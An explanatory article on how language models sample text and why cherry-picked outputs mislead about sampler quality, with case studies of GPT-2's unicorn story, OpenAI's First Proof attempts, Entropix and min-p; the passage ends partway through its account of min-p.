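# Why anecdotal demonstrations mislead about the output quality of generative models, and how to compare sampling methods fairly

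## How text is sampled from a language model, and what a claim of better output means

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or sound after training on a large collection of examples. Generative models that produce text are called language models, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. The same model can produce good or bad text depending on how the request is worded and on a few numerical settings, so users and researchers keep proposing better wordings and settings, and new methods of choosing words. Many support these proposals with an anecdotal demonstration, meaning that they offer one or a few outputs as evidence without saying how many others were left out. How much such a demonstration can establish depends on how a language model produces text and how much chance affects the result.

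### Next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a user's prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program picks one token, appends it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Turning probabilities into text in this way is called decoding, and the rule that picks each token is called a sampler.

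Most samplers pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Suppose the prompt is "The cat slept on the" and only five tokens can follow: "sofa" with a probability of 50%, "floor" with 24%, "bed" with 12%, "roof" with 8% and "piano" with 6%. Two runs then pick the same token only about a third of the time (the sum of the squared probabilities is 0.33). Once they differ, the model continues from two different texts, so the two stories are unlikely to converge again.

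Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, but on real servers it often still gives different outputs for the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports an experiment in which a model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding and produced 80 different texts. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. The answers differed because the load on the server varied. A busy server processes more requests together, which changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order slightly changes the sum, and this can change which token is most probable when two are nearly tied. With software that fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

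A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, so the same seed with the same model, prompt and settings should give the same text. According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion*, the company's servers make only a "best effort" at this, and the company has deprecated the seed setting. People who run models on their own machines can reproduce text more reliably. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an open-source server that accepts a seed with every request and also fixes the order of arithmetic. A published seed lets others reproduce a demonstration, but it isn't evidence that the output is typical, because the person who published it may have tried fifty seeds and chosen the best result.

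### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Temperature is a number, T, that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If zᵢ is the model's score for token i, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and only makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is therefore exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T). A T below 1 widens every gap and a T above 1 narrows it. As T approaches 0 all the probability moves to the top token, which gives greedy decoding. For the five words above, the numbers work out as follows.

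| Token | Score z | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 2.12 | 62.4% | 50.0% | 39.4% |
| floor | 1.39 | 21.9% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| bed | 0.69 | 8.1% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| roof | 0.29 | 4.6% | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| piano | 0.00 | 3.0% | 6.0% | 9.6% |

"Sofa" is about 21 times as likely as "piano" at T = 0.7, 8 times at T = 1.0 and 4 times at T = 1.5. Raising the temperature has a larger effect in a real vocabulary, where thousands of unlikely tokens share the probability that the likely ones lose. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model completes a sentence defining a rainbow by the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The model gave "light" a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 and 34.4% at temperature 3.

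A temperature of 3 is unusually high for writing a definition. The usual defaults lie between 0.6 and 1.0, according to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026). Some recent commercial models don't let users change the temperature at all. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a gateway to many companies' models, Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature other than its default. A user reported the same restriction on a GPT-5 model in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. People therefore experiment with samplers mostly on models whose weights anyone can download.

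Plain temperature sampling draws from the adjusted probabilities without removing any tokens, so it can pick from the tail, the many tokens that are each very unlikely. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) attributes the incoherence of text sampled directly from a model's probabilities to this tail, whose tokens are individually unreliable but together hold a substantial share of the probability. If the tail holds just 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token text has an 87% chance of containing at least one tail token, and the model has to continue from that token as though it belonged there.

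A truncation sampler discards the least probable tokens before drawing. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced under the name nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either rule then rescales the survivors so that they sum to one. (Min-p, a later rule, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.) Here are the five words again, with k = 3 and p = 0.8, and with temperature applied first:

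| Token | Top-k, T = 0.7 | Top-k, T = 1.0 | Top-k, T = 1.5 | Top-p, T = 0.7 | Top-p, T = 1.0 | Top-p, T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 67.5% | 58.1% | 50.0% | 74.0% | 58.1% | 43.6% |
| floor | 23.7% | 27.9% | 30.7% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 26.7% |
| bed | 8.8% | 14.0% | 19.3% | – | 14.0% | 16.8% |
| roof | – | – | – | – | – | 12.8% |
| piano | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Top-k keeps the same three words at every temperature, because temperature never changes their order. Top-p keeps two words at T = 0.7, where "sofa" and "floor" hold 84% of the probability, and four at T = 1.5, where the first three hold 79%. This flexibility was the argument for top-p, since no single k suits both prompts that dozens of words could follow and prompts that only one could.

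The order of operations also matters, so two people can both report "top-p 0.8, temperature 1.5" and have used different samplers. Some programs truncate before applying temperature. La Rosa says that llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models at home, does this by default. In the example, truncating first would make top-p keep three words instead of four at T = 1.5, and the probability of "roof" would fall from 12.8% to zero.

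### Quality and diversity

Quality is how good each output is, and diversity is how much the outputs differ from one another. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) quantified both in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. They defined a method's quality Q as the average human rating of the texts it produces, and its diversity H as the entropy of its distribution, which is the average of −log p(x) over the texts x it produces. Entropy is zero when a method always gives the same text and grows as the probability spreads out. In the five-word example, it rises from 1.55 bits at T = 0.7 to 1.90 at T = 1.0 and 2.12 at T = 1.5. It would be 2.32 bits if all five words were equally likely.

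They then scored a method by Q + λH, where λ is the weight given to variety for a particular task. A translator wants one accurate rendering, so λ is close to zero. In conversation, λ is larger. "I don't know" is a reasonable reply once, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but a chatbot that gives it on every turn is useless. "Better output" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone has chosen λ, at least roughly.

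A sampler can easily improve the quality of its output by reducing its diversity, and a test that measures only quality will miss the loss. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Caccia and colleagues, 2018) showed this for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by competing against a second network that tries to tell their output from real data. Several papers had reported that GANs wrote better text than ordinarily trained models. One of their tests scored only how plausible the sentences were under a reference model, with lower scores better. The best of four published GANs scored 6.91 and the ordinary model 9.40. Caccia and colleagues then lowered the ordinary model's temperature without changing its training. It scored 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001, well ahead of every GAN. But at 0.001 a model gives nearly the same sentence every time. Another measure then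 in use would have given a perfect score to one good sentence repeated forever.

Conversely, a sampler at a high temperature will look inventive in a test that counts only unusual words. The remedy is to run each method at several settings and compare quality where diversity is equal. Zhang and colleagues did this with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, using 48 prompts and more than 38,000 paired ratings. At equal entropy, plain temperature sampling, top-k and top-p gave text of similar quality over a wide range. They differed only when diversity was low, where top-p did best, followed by top-k and then plain temperature sampling. Nadeem, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, made a similar comparison on a smaller version of GPT-2 and found no significant difference anywhere in the range. The two results conflict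 at low diversity, and both come from a model that is now very old, so neither is enough to show which sampler suits a current one. They do suggest that much of the apparent difference between samplers comes from how safe or varied the text is at the settings used.

### What a claim of better output asserts

Someone who shares a screenshot of an impressive output may mean that a model can produce such text, that it usually does, or that method A produces it more often, or produces better text, than method B.

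An anecdote is good evidence that a model can do something. It takes only one genuine output, reported with the prompt and settings so that others can try it. A single output can also refute a sweeping claim, such as the claim that a model never invents a quotation.

Showing that a model usually writes well requires counting how often it does. Someone has to choose the prompts before seeing any output, run each of them, several times if possible, and report all the results, including failures. A chosen example provides very little evidence of frequency. Suppose one model writes a good story on 10% of attempts and another on 60%. In 30 attempts, a user has a 96% chance of getting at least one good story from the weaker model and is almost certain to get one from the stronger model. If the user publishes only the best story, a reader can hardly tell which model wrote it.

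Even an honest count of method A's good outputs doesn't show how method B would have done, so a fair comparison tests both on the same prompts, at similar levels of diversity. Both should also get the same tuning budget, which is the number of settings tried before the best result is reported, because the best of twenty settings will tend to beat the best of one by luck alone. People who rate the texts should not know which method produced which, a practice called blinded judgement, because a rater who hopes for an improvement is likely to find one.

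The existing method in such a comparison is the baseline. A control is a comparison condition that differs from the new method only in the feature under test. Suppose a new truncation sampler at temperature 1.5 produces livelier stories than top-p sampling at temperature 0.7. The top-p setup is a reasonable baseline if people currently use it, but the higher temperature alone may explain the livelier stories. Sampling at temperature 1.5 without truncation is the control that would show whether truncation added anything.

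Now suppose that blinded raters read one story from the new sampler and one from the control for each of 100 prompts, and prefer the new sampler's story 62 times. The win rate, the share of comparisons that a method wins, is 62%. Another 100 prompts would give a somewhat different figure, and a confidence interval measures this uncertainty. The 95% interval runs from about 52% to 71%; if researchers repeated the whole study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true win rate. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if raters had no preference. Here it is 0.02, below the customary threshold of 0.05. People often misread this as a 2% chance that the two samplers are equally good. With 31 wins out of 50, the win rate would still be 62%, but the interval would run from 48% to 74% and the p-value would be 0.12, so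 the result would be too weak to rule out an even split.

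## OpenAI's GPT-2 unicorn story: the best of ten attempts

OpenAI's blog post *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale, so it released only a much smaller version. Most readers therefore couldn't try the full model and judged its writing by the eight samples in the post.

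The best known of these began with a human-written prompt about a scientist who discovers a herd of unicorns in a remote Andean valley and finds that they speak perfect English. GPT-2 continued it as a news report of about 350 words. The report named the animals Ovid's Unicorn and quoted a biologist, Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, on their language and ancestry.

OpenAI labelled the story "machine-written, 10 tries" and gave a count for each of the other samples. A report of stolen nuclear material, a description of GPT-2 itself and a battle from *The Lord of the Rings* each took one try, and a report of Miley Cyrus shoplifting took two. An essay on the American Civil War took 5, while a speech by a robotic John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling took 25 each. The eight samples took 70 tries in total. "10 tries" could mean that OpenAI stopped at the first good story, on the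 tenth try, or generated ten and kept the best. The second seems more likely because 5, 10 and 25 are round numbers.

OpenAI also estimated that GPT-2 wrote reasonable samples about half the time on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and said it could do poorly on technical or esoteric topics. The post listed typical failures, including repetition, abrupt changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water. In a footnote, OpenAI admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking", since it had chosen which samples to show, but said it thought them "not too unrepresentative".

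Readers could compare the chosen samples with unchosen ones. OpenAI put two files of raw GPT-2 text in its code repository, one from plain sampling at temperature 1 and the other from top-k sampling with k = 40. GPT-2 wrote these texts without a prompt, so they don't show how often it would have succeeded with the unicorn prompt. OpenAI later added continuations of real web pages, and in May 2019 it released about 250,000 texts for each combination of model size and sampling setting. One reader on the forum Tildes found some of the raw samples "definitely not nearly as good" as those in the post, but still extremely impressive.

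### How the press presented the samples

Some journalists reported the counts. Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, gave both the ten attempts and the 50% figure. McCall (2019), in *This AI Tool Is So Terrifying, Its Creators Don't Want To Release It*, printed the opening of the unicorn story as "an example piece" and described GPT-2's usual failures, but did not mention the ten attempts. Its readers had no reason to think the story was better than GPT-2's usual output. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, most coverage was about the decision to withhold the model, and few outlets reported the research straightforwardly.

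Later that year *The Economist* published an interview with GPT-2 and called its answers "unedited". The scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in The Gradient's *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation* that the journalist had picked each answer from five, for coherence and humour. If half of a model's answers are coherent, it has about one chance in a thousand of answering ten questions in a row coherently. Letting an editor choose from five answers to each question raises that chance to 73%.

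The economist Erik Brynjolfsson tweeted that the answers were more coherent than those of many humans, and later issued a correction. By Marcus's count, people retweeted the original about 75 times as often as the correction. Marcus also gave an example of selective quotation, in which an OpenAI executive quoted one judge's fairly favourable review of an essay by GPT-2 without mentioning that other judges were much harsher. One of them wrote that the essay didn't answer the question.

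### The arithmetic of choosing

Suppose a "new" method and an "old" one are identical. Someone generates ten texts with the new method and one with the old, then publishes the best of the ten beside the single text. Each of the eleven texts is equally likely to be the best, because they all come from the same source. Ten of them are from the new method, so it looks better with probability 10/11, or about 91%. With n texts from the new method and one from the old, the probability is n/(n + 1), whatever the distribution of quality, as long as there are no ties.

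The apparent improvement depends on how much quality varies between texts, which the standard deviation measures. If quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best of ten texts is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. That is enough to hide a serious defect. A method whose texts are on average 1.5 standard deviations worse than its rival's would win only 14% of comparisons between single texts, but about half if its promoter compared the best of ten with a single text from the rival.

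The table gives the same figures for the numbers of tries in OpenAI's post. Its last column is for the two models described earlier, which write good stories on 10% and 60% of attempts. It applies to a reader who sees one good story, knows how many texts the publisher generated, and has no other evidence about which model wrote it.

| Texts generated | Chance that the best beats one text from an identical method | Average of the best, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that the stronger model wrote the good story |
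|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.00 | 86% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.56 | 82% |
| 5 | 83% | 1.16 | 71% |
| 10 | 91% | 1.54 | 61% |
| 25 | 96% | 1.97 | 52% |

A good story on the first try is fairly strong evidence for the stronger model, but a good story after 25 tries barely helps to tell the two models apart. Readers need to know the number of tries to tell which row applies, so OpenAI's labels were useful.

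Choosing the prompt has a similar effect. If two methods are equally good, each has an even chance of doing better on any given prompt, and with five prompts the chance that at least one favours the new method is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%. A promoter can publish only that prompt and truthfully label both outputs "first try". OpenAI's "first try" labels have this weakness because OpenAI didn't say how many prompts it had run. At a success rate of 50%, running six prompts once each would produce three first-try successes on average.

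Publishing every prompt doesn't help if someone still chooses the outputs. If a new method is identical to the old one and each produces one text for each of five prompts, the new method has a 3% chance of winning all five comparisons. If its text for each prompt is instead the best of ten, the chance is 62%. The same applies to choosing the best of several sampler settings or model versions, as later cases show.

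### What one example can prove

Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, defended the demonstration. Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, had worked on dialogue systems and in late 2016 had searched one system's output for a single sentence that sounded plausible in its conversation. Compared with that output, Lowe wrote, the unicorn story was "an incredible result regardless of the amount of cherry-picking". Lowe would have been moderately impressed if a model had only kept the name Jorge Pérez to the end of the story. Lowe also wanted to know how many prompts OpenAI had tried, but noted that few papers, including Lowe's own, reported even the number of samples behind each example.

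This defence is sound for claims about what GPT-2 could do. Choosing among ten texts is very unlikely to turn up something that a model almost never writes. If an older model would have written a story this coherent once in a million attempts, only about one in 100,000 sets of ten would have included one. Because the number of attempts was reported, readers can also estimate a rough lower limit on GPT-2's success rate with the unicorn prompt. At a rate of 0.5%, ten tries would have had only a 5% chance of including a good story, so the true rate was probably higher.

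An example proves an ability to write only if the model didn't copy it. GPT-2 could reproduce the Gettysburg Address from its opening lines, because the speech appeared many times in its training data. OpenAI therefore measured what share of the eight-word sequences in GPT-2's texts also occurred in the training data. The overlap was less than 1% for most of the texts, compared with a median of 2.6% for human-written web pages that OpenAI had kept out of training. Lowe found this fairly convincing evidence that GPT-2 was doing more than repeating its training data.

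Examples are also useful for finding faults. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-2 was right 63% of the time. The previous record was 59%, and people score more than 95%. The samples show what GPT-2's mistakes looked like, which these scores can't, even though OpenAI had chosen the samples for their quality. The unicorns have a "distinctive horn" in one sentence and four horns in the next. In the Tolkien battle, Gimli is in the thick of the fighting but hasn't taken part in it. The Civil War essay credits Thomas Jefferson with a sentence that John Adams wrote. A researcher who reads these can see that GPT-2 kept its style much better than its facts, and can design a test that counts contradictions.

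An example is much weaker evidence about a decoding method. In September 2019 the GitHub user leogao2 (2019) posted a continuation of the unicorn prompt by the small public version of GPT-2. The settings were a top-k of 2, a repetition penalty and a beam width of 8, meaning the program kept eight candidate continuations at once. The user described the text as "an unmodified sample", which rules out editing but not selection from several samples. Even if it was the first attempt, it could not show that these settings helped without a control.

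### OpenAI's First Proof attempts in 2026

OpenAI also chose among attempts in a more recent demonstration. On 5 February 2026 eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems for AI systems to solve within about a week, as Scientific American reported. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and published its attempts on 14 February. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which OpenAI published six days later, explains how it obtained them. For some problems OpenAI presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry approaches that looked promising, and asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts commented on them. The model was still in training, and it solved some of the problems only after several more days of training.

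OpenAI believed that at least five of the ten proofs were probably correct. It initially thought the proof for problem 2 was also probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The staff who judged the attempts could evidently mistake a wrong proof for a correct one.

Selection does less harm here than it does with stories. A proof is correct whether it came first or fifth, so the successful attempts are good evidence that the model, with this much help, could solve research problems. OpenAI also published an attempt at every problem, so readers didn't have to wonder about missing prompts, as Lowe had in 2019. But "a few attempts" is vaguer than "10 tries", and because people helped the model, we can't tell how often it would have succeeded alone. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a properly controlled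 evaluation and said it wanted to discuss a more rigorous one with the organisers.

The organisers ran a second round with new problems, and the results came out in June 2026. Scientific American reported that the best model got six or seven of the ten basically right. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gave its score as six. Because the problems were different, we can't tell from the June score how many of February's five successes depended on retries and human selection. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to rerun the February model on the February problems with a fixed number of attempts and no help.

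## Entropix: a sampler promoted through example outputs

In October 2024 a programmer using the name xjdr released Entropix, an open-source sampler that chooses its method for each token based on how uncertain the model is. A month earlier OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to write out a long "chain of thought" (CoT) before answering. In the project's README, *entropix*, xjdr-alt said the goal was to simulate "something similar to o1's CoT" with existing models. In *What is entropix doing?*, the blogger Kellogg (2024) described the appeal: "No re-training, no fine-tuning, just slap some code on the last step".

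Kellogg reproduced an output that xjdr had posted, in which a model answered whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. Many large models got this wrong, perhaps because version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9. This model, which had only a billion parameters and was running under Entropix, added 0.1 to each number to get 10 and 9.21, and correctly concluded that 9.9 is larger. Kellogg found the added 0.1 strange but was impressed that the model had outperformed models 10 or 100 times its size. The post didn't include an answer from the same model under an ordinary sampler, which would have been a more useful comparison.

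Within days, other programmers were adapting the code to new hardware and models. In *Entropy-based "Shrek Sampling"* (a nickname for Entropix), Durner shared a visualisation from one of these versions, which used the same question about 9.9 and 9.11. Durner also asked Pierre-Carl Langlais, a co-founder of the AI company Pleias, whether the excitement was justified. Langlais, who had run Entropix on an even smaller model, liked the approach but said it "definitely needs more testing".

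On 20 October, Kellogg's *Why is entropix important?* (2024) offered as evidence a chart of gains over "some unspecified baseline" and mentioned, without figures, a second implementation with "corroborating results". Kellogg called Entropix "a fairly crude set of heuristics" and told readers not to take its forthcoming benchmark scores too seriously, because the method could improve much further. Readers who followed that advice could have dismissed any score, good or bad. Five days later, in the forum thread *Detecting when LLMs are uncertain* (2024), a machine-learning practitioner complained of having seen few benchmarks "or anything beyond general hyping". In November, Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2024) recommended Entropix with a Qwen model for writing code, on the evidence that plots of the model's uncertainty looked clearer than those of a Llama model.

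xjdr wrote in the README that "the initial eval results look incredible" but gave no numbers and said the first set of evaluations was unfinished. The README still said this in March 2026, and no results or paper appear to have followed. According to SourcePulse's statistics page, *entropix*, more than 3,400 GitHub users had starred the project, but its last change came about a month after its creation.

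### Entropy and varentropy

At every step, Entropix computes two numbers from the next-token probabilities and bases its decisions on them. One is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, the measure of diversity used earlier, applied here to a single token. The other is varentropy, V = Σ pᵢ (log pᵢ + H)². This is the variance of surprisal, −log p, which is large for unlikely tokens.

Suppose that only two tokens are possible, each with a probability of 0.5. Using natural logarithms, both have a surprisal of 0.69, so H is 0.69 and V is 0. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the surprisals are 0.11 and 2.30, and

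H = 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.33

V = 0.9 × (0.11 − 0.33)² + 0.1 × (2.30 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.43

The second pair has less entropy and more varentropy, so the two numbers measure different things. Entropix classifies each as high or low and takes a different action for each combination. The table lists the actions as Kellogg described them, with an invented set of probabilities for each action.

| Entropy | Varentropy | Example | H | V | Action |
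|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | One token at 99.9%, another at 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | Take the most probable token |
| High | Low | Ten tokens at 10% each | 2.30 | 0.00 | Insert a pause or a prompt to reason |
| Low | High | One token at 95%, 1,000 sharing 5% | 0.54 | 4.61 | Follow several continuations and keep the best |
| High | High | One token at 50%, 1,000 sharing 50% | 4.15 | 11.93 | Draw again |

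The varentropy formula uses only the probabilities for the current token, although Kellogg compared varentropy to the slope of a landscape and took a high value to mean that the text might go wrong a few tokens later. In the third row, one token is far more likely than any other, and the high varentropy comes from a long tail of unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 would take the most likely token, and it isn't obvious that branching is better.

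The full program was more complicated than the table. According to Southbridge Research's *Entropixplained*, a guide to the code, it also used measurements of the model's attention (the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one) and adjusted temperature, top-k and top-p during generation. This gave xjdr many numbers to set.

There were good reasons to try something like this. Wang and Zhou had already found, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, that models would write out their reasoning unprompted if the decoding method explored alternatives to the most probable token. Later, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reported that only a minority of tokens in chains of thought have high entropy. These are often connecting words such as "however", "thus" and "wait", after which the reasoning can go in different directions. But entropy is an imperfect measure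 of doubt about an answer. People in the forum thread pointed out that it can be high merely because several synonyms would fit, and that a model can be "confidently wrong".

### What else could explain the examples

Even if xjdr had posted an ordinary sampler's wrong answer next to the correct one, without choosing the pair from many, readers could not have concluded that measuring uncertainty caused the difference.

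Entropix can use more computation than ordinary sampling, because inserted words lengthen the answer and branching produces text that the user never sees. Extra attempts improve accuracy even without a measure of uncertainty. If a model picks the correct one of two possible answers 60% of the time, a majority vote over 11 independent attempts is correct 75% of the time. A fair comparison is with a majority vote over ordinary answers that use the same total number of tokens as Entropix, including its discarded branches.

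Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious Next Token Prediction*, tested a related method and reported both its accuracy and the number of tokens it used. When entropy is high, their program writes several continuations up to the next punctuation mark and keeps the one whose tokens are most probable on average under the model. On 200 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, the method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 41.5% to 47.1%, but the average answer took 870 tokens instead of 290. A vote over three ordinary answers would have used as many tokens. Their main comparison includes only a vote over 40 answers, which scored 56.0% with 11,700 tokens, so it doesn't show which method is better when both use the same number of tokens. With a smaller model, the vote over 40 answers scored only 29.5% on MATH, but their method scored 37.7% with less than a tenth of the tokens,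 so extra computation can't explain that gain.

The inserted words might also help by themselves, because a word such as "Wait" can make a model reconsider its answer whether or not the program inserts it at a moment of uncertainty. *Oops, Wait* (2026) traces how the probability of the answer changes as a model reasons. It finds that "wait" usually introduces a new line of thought before a jump in that probability, and a check of an answer already reached after the jump. To test whether timing matters, a researcher could insert the same words equally often at random positions. If accuracy rose just as much, Entropix's measure of uncertainty would not be improving accuracy.

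Someone who adjusts the thresholds for "high" and "low" while looking at outputs for a question will probably find a setting that works on that question. xjdr didn't explain how the thresholds behind the example were chosen, but wrote that a more advanced version of the sampler would need "heavy tuning". To control for this, a tester can choose the thresholds on one set of questions, then run the sampler once on new ones, giving the ordinary sampler the same amount of tuning.

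The question about 9.9 and 9.11 was also a poor test because it was already famous, so it might have been in a model's training data, and because a guess has an even chance of being right. A fairer test would use several hundred new pairs of decimals. The number with more digits should be the larger in half of them, so that a model can't score well by always choosing the shorter one.

### Later tests of related methods

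A developer who cited Entropix as a starting point tested a related idea on 200 MATH problems. The forum post *cybernetic entropy control* describes a feedback controller that measures entropy at each token and adjusts temperature and the min-p threshold to keep entropy near a target. With fixed settings, Qwen3.5 2B solved 120 of the problems. The developer then ran nine versions of the controller and announced a 3% improvement based on the best one.

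| What the controller adjusted | Target entropy | Problems solved in each run, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed settings) | – | 120 |
| Temperature and min-p | 0.3 | 100, 104, 109 |
| Temperature and min-p | 0.1 | 109, 115, 116 |
| Min-p only | 0.1 | 106, 121, 127 |

Seven of the nine runs did worse than the fixed settings, and their average was 112. A controller with no effect would have had about a 90% chance of beating the single baseline run at least once in nine attempts. The developer acknowledged that the sample was small and the controller untuned, and recommended against controlling temperature because doing so changes the entropy the controller measures. xjdr's README contains no comparable set of results, but this developer published every run, so readers can see that the runs give no good evidence of an improvement.

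The largest test of a related method is *EAGer* (Scalena, Zotos and colleagues, 2025), which used four models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. The method begins with one answer to each question. Wherever entropy exceeds a threshold, it splits the answer in two, continuing one copy with the most probable token and the other with the second most probable. It stops splitting at 32 answers. The baseline writes 32 separate answers to every question. EAGer saves tokens because branches share the text before a split, and easy questions may not cause any splits. Scalena and colleagues chose each model's threshold on ten MATH problems and kept it for all the other tests, rather than tuning it to each benchmark.

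They also tested two versions that spend some of the saved computation on further attempts. One retries questions that reached the limit of 32 answers, and the other retries questions with no correct answer so far. The second version requires an answer key, which is reasonable when training a model on problems with known solutions, but a user asking a new question has no key. Retrying only the failures also can't reduce the number of questions with at least one correct answer, which was the main measure.

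On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, Scalena and colleagues report gains of up to 37% with the answer key and 12% without it. Both figures match the results of the smallest model, SmolLM 3B, which found at least one correct answer to 16 problems under the baseline, 18 under EAGer without the key and 22 with it. The baseline did badly because the model often got stuck repeating "The answer is:". At a temperature of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the baseline solved 19 problems, about as many as EAGer without the key at 0.6, but it needed about three times as many tokens. For this model, a better temperature could account for the 12% gain in problems solved, but not for the token savings.

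The results are clearer for the three larger models. The table compares the baseline with the simplest version of EAGer, which uses no answer key and makes no further attempts. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the majority-vote answer was correct. GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, and HumanEval Plus contains programming tasks.

| Model | Test | Baseline accuracy | EAGer accuracy | Tokens saved |
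|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | AIME 2025 | 70% | 70% | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B | GPQA-Diamond | 51% | 51% | 29% |
| Qwen3 4B | HumanEval Plus | 82% | 79% | 63% |
| DeepSeek 8B | AIME 2025 | 67% | 60% | 64% |
| DeepSeek 8B | GPQA-Diamond | 15% | 25% | 46% |
| DeepSeek 8B | HumanEval Plus | 90% | 85% | 16% |
| GPT-oss 20B | AIME 2025 | 83% | 80% | 50% |
| GPT-oss 20B | GPQA-Diamond | 68% | 71% | 42% |
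| GPT-oss 20B | HumanEval Plus | 83% | 88% | 40% |

Accuracy rose in three cases, fell in four and stayed the same in two, while EAGer used fewer tokens in all nine. This is good evidence that branching can save computation, but not that it makes answers more accurate. It also doesn't show that entropy is the right signal for when to branch, because sharing the opening text between answers saves tokens wherever the program splits them. Scalena and colleagues didn't test branching at random points, which would have settled this.

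Other researchers have found better evidence that uncertain passages are worth spending extra computation on. *Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across several models, branching at uncertain tokens solved more problems than independent sampling did. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) speeds up a slow method that repeatedly resamples parts of an answer, by up to 9.8 times, by skipping the parts with low entropy. Over eight seeds, this significantly improved accuracy on MATH500 and made no significant difference on HumanEval or GPQA. Accuracy on MATH500 fell only when the threshold was so high that the program also skipped uncertain parts. The original method's accuracy varied by about four percentage points between seeds, so a single run could easily have hidden a moderate gain or produced a false one.

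None of these tests used Entropix, with its four actions and inserted words. The later results make xjdr's basic idea more credible, especially as a way to save computation. But xjdr wanted reasoning like o1's, and the success of a related method can't explain why a small model once answered a famous question correctly. Since the code is public, anyone could run that model on new questions with and without Entropix, and add the controls for extra computation and inserted words.

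## Min-p sampling: what its human ratings showed when reanalysed

xjdr published no measurements for Entropix, but the developers of another sampler, min-p, published many. They ran benchmarks, had a language model judge stories, paid people to rate stories, and posted the raters' scores online. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed those scores and concluded that they did not support the developers' claims.

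Andrew Baker devised min-p and shared it with hobbyists who run language models at home. Nguyen and colleagues, including Baker, then claimed that it improves the quality and diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. In the published abstract, they reported a "clear preference" for min-p in human evaluations. Their paper received the 18th highest review scores at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, and was selected for an oral presentation.

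### How min-p chooses tokens

Min-p compares every token with the most probable one. The user sets a number called p_base, usually 0.05 or 0.1, and the sampler keeps token i if

pᵢ ≥ p_base × p_max

where p_max is the probability of the most probable token. It then rescales the survivors, as top-k and top-p do. For the five words that could follow "The cat slept on the", p_max is 50% at temperature 1. A p_base of 0.2 gives a threshold of 10%, which keeps "sofa", "floor" and "bed". If the model gave "sofa" 90%, the threshold would rise to 18% and only "sofa" would survive.

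Like top-p, min-p is meant to keep few tokens when one is clearly right and many when several would do, but top-p has trouble at high temperatures. Heating moves probability to thousands of tail tokens, and top-p has to admit many of them to reach a total of, say, 90%. Min-p doesn't depend on that total. Because the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T), its rule is the same as keeping every token whose score satisfies

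z_max − zᵢ ≤ T × ln(1 / p_base)

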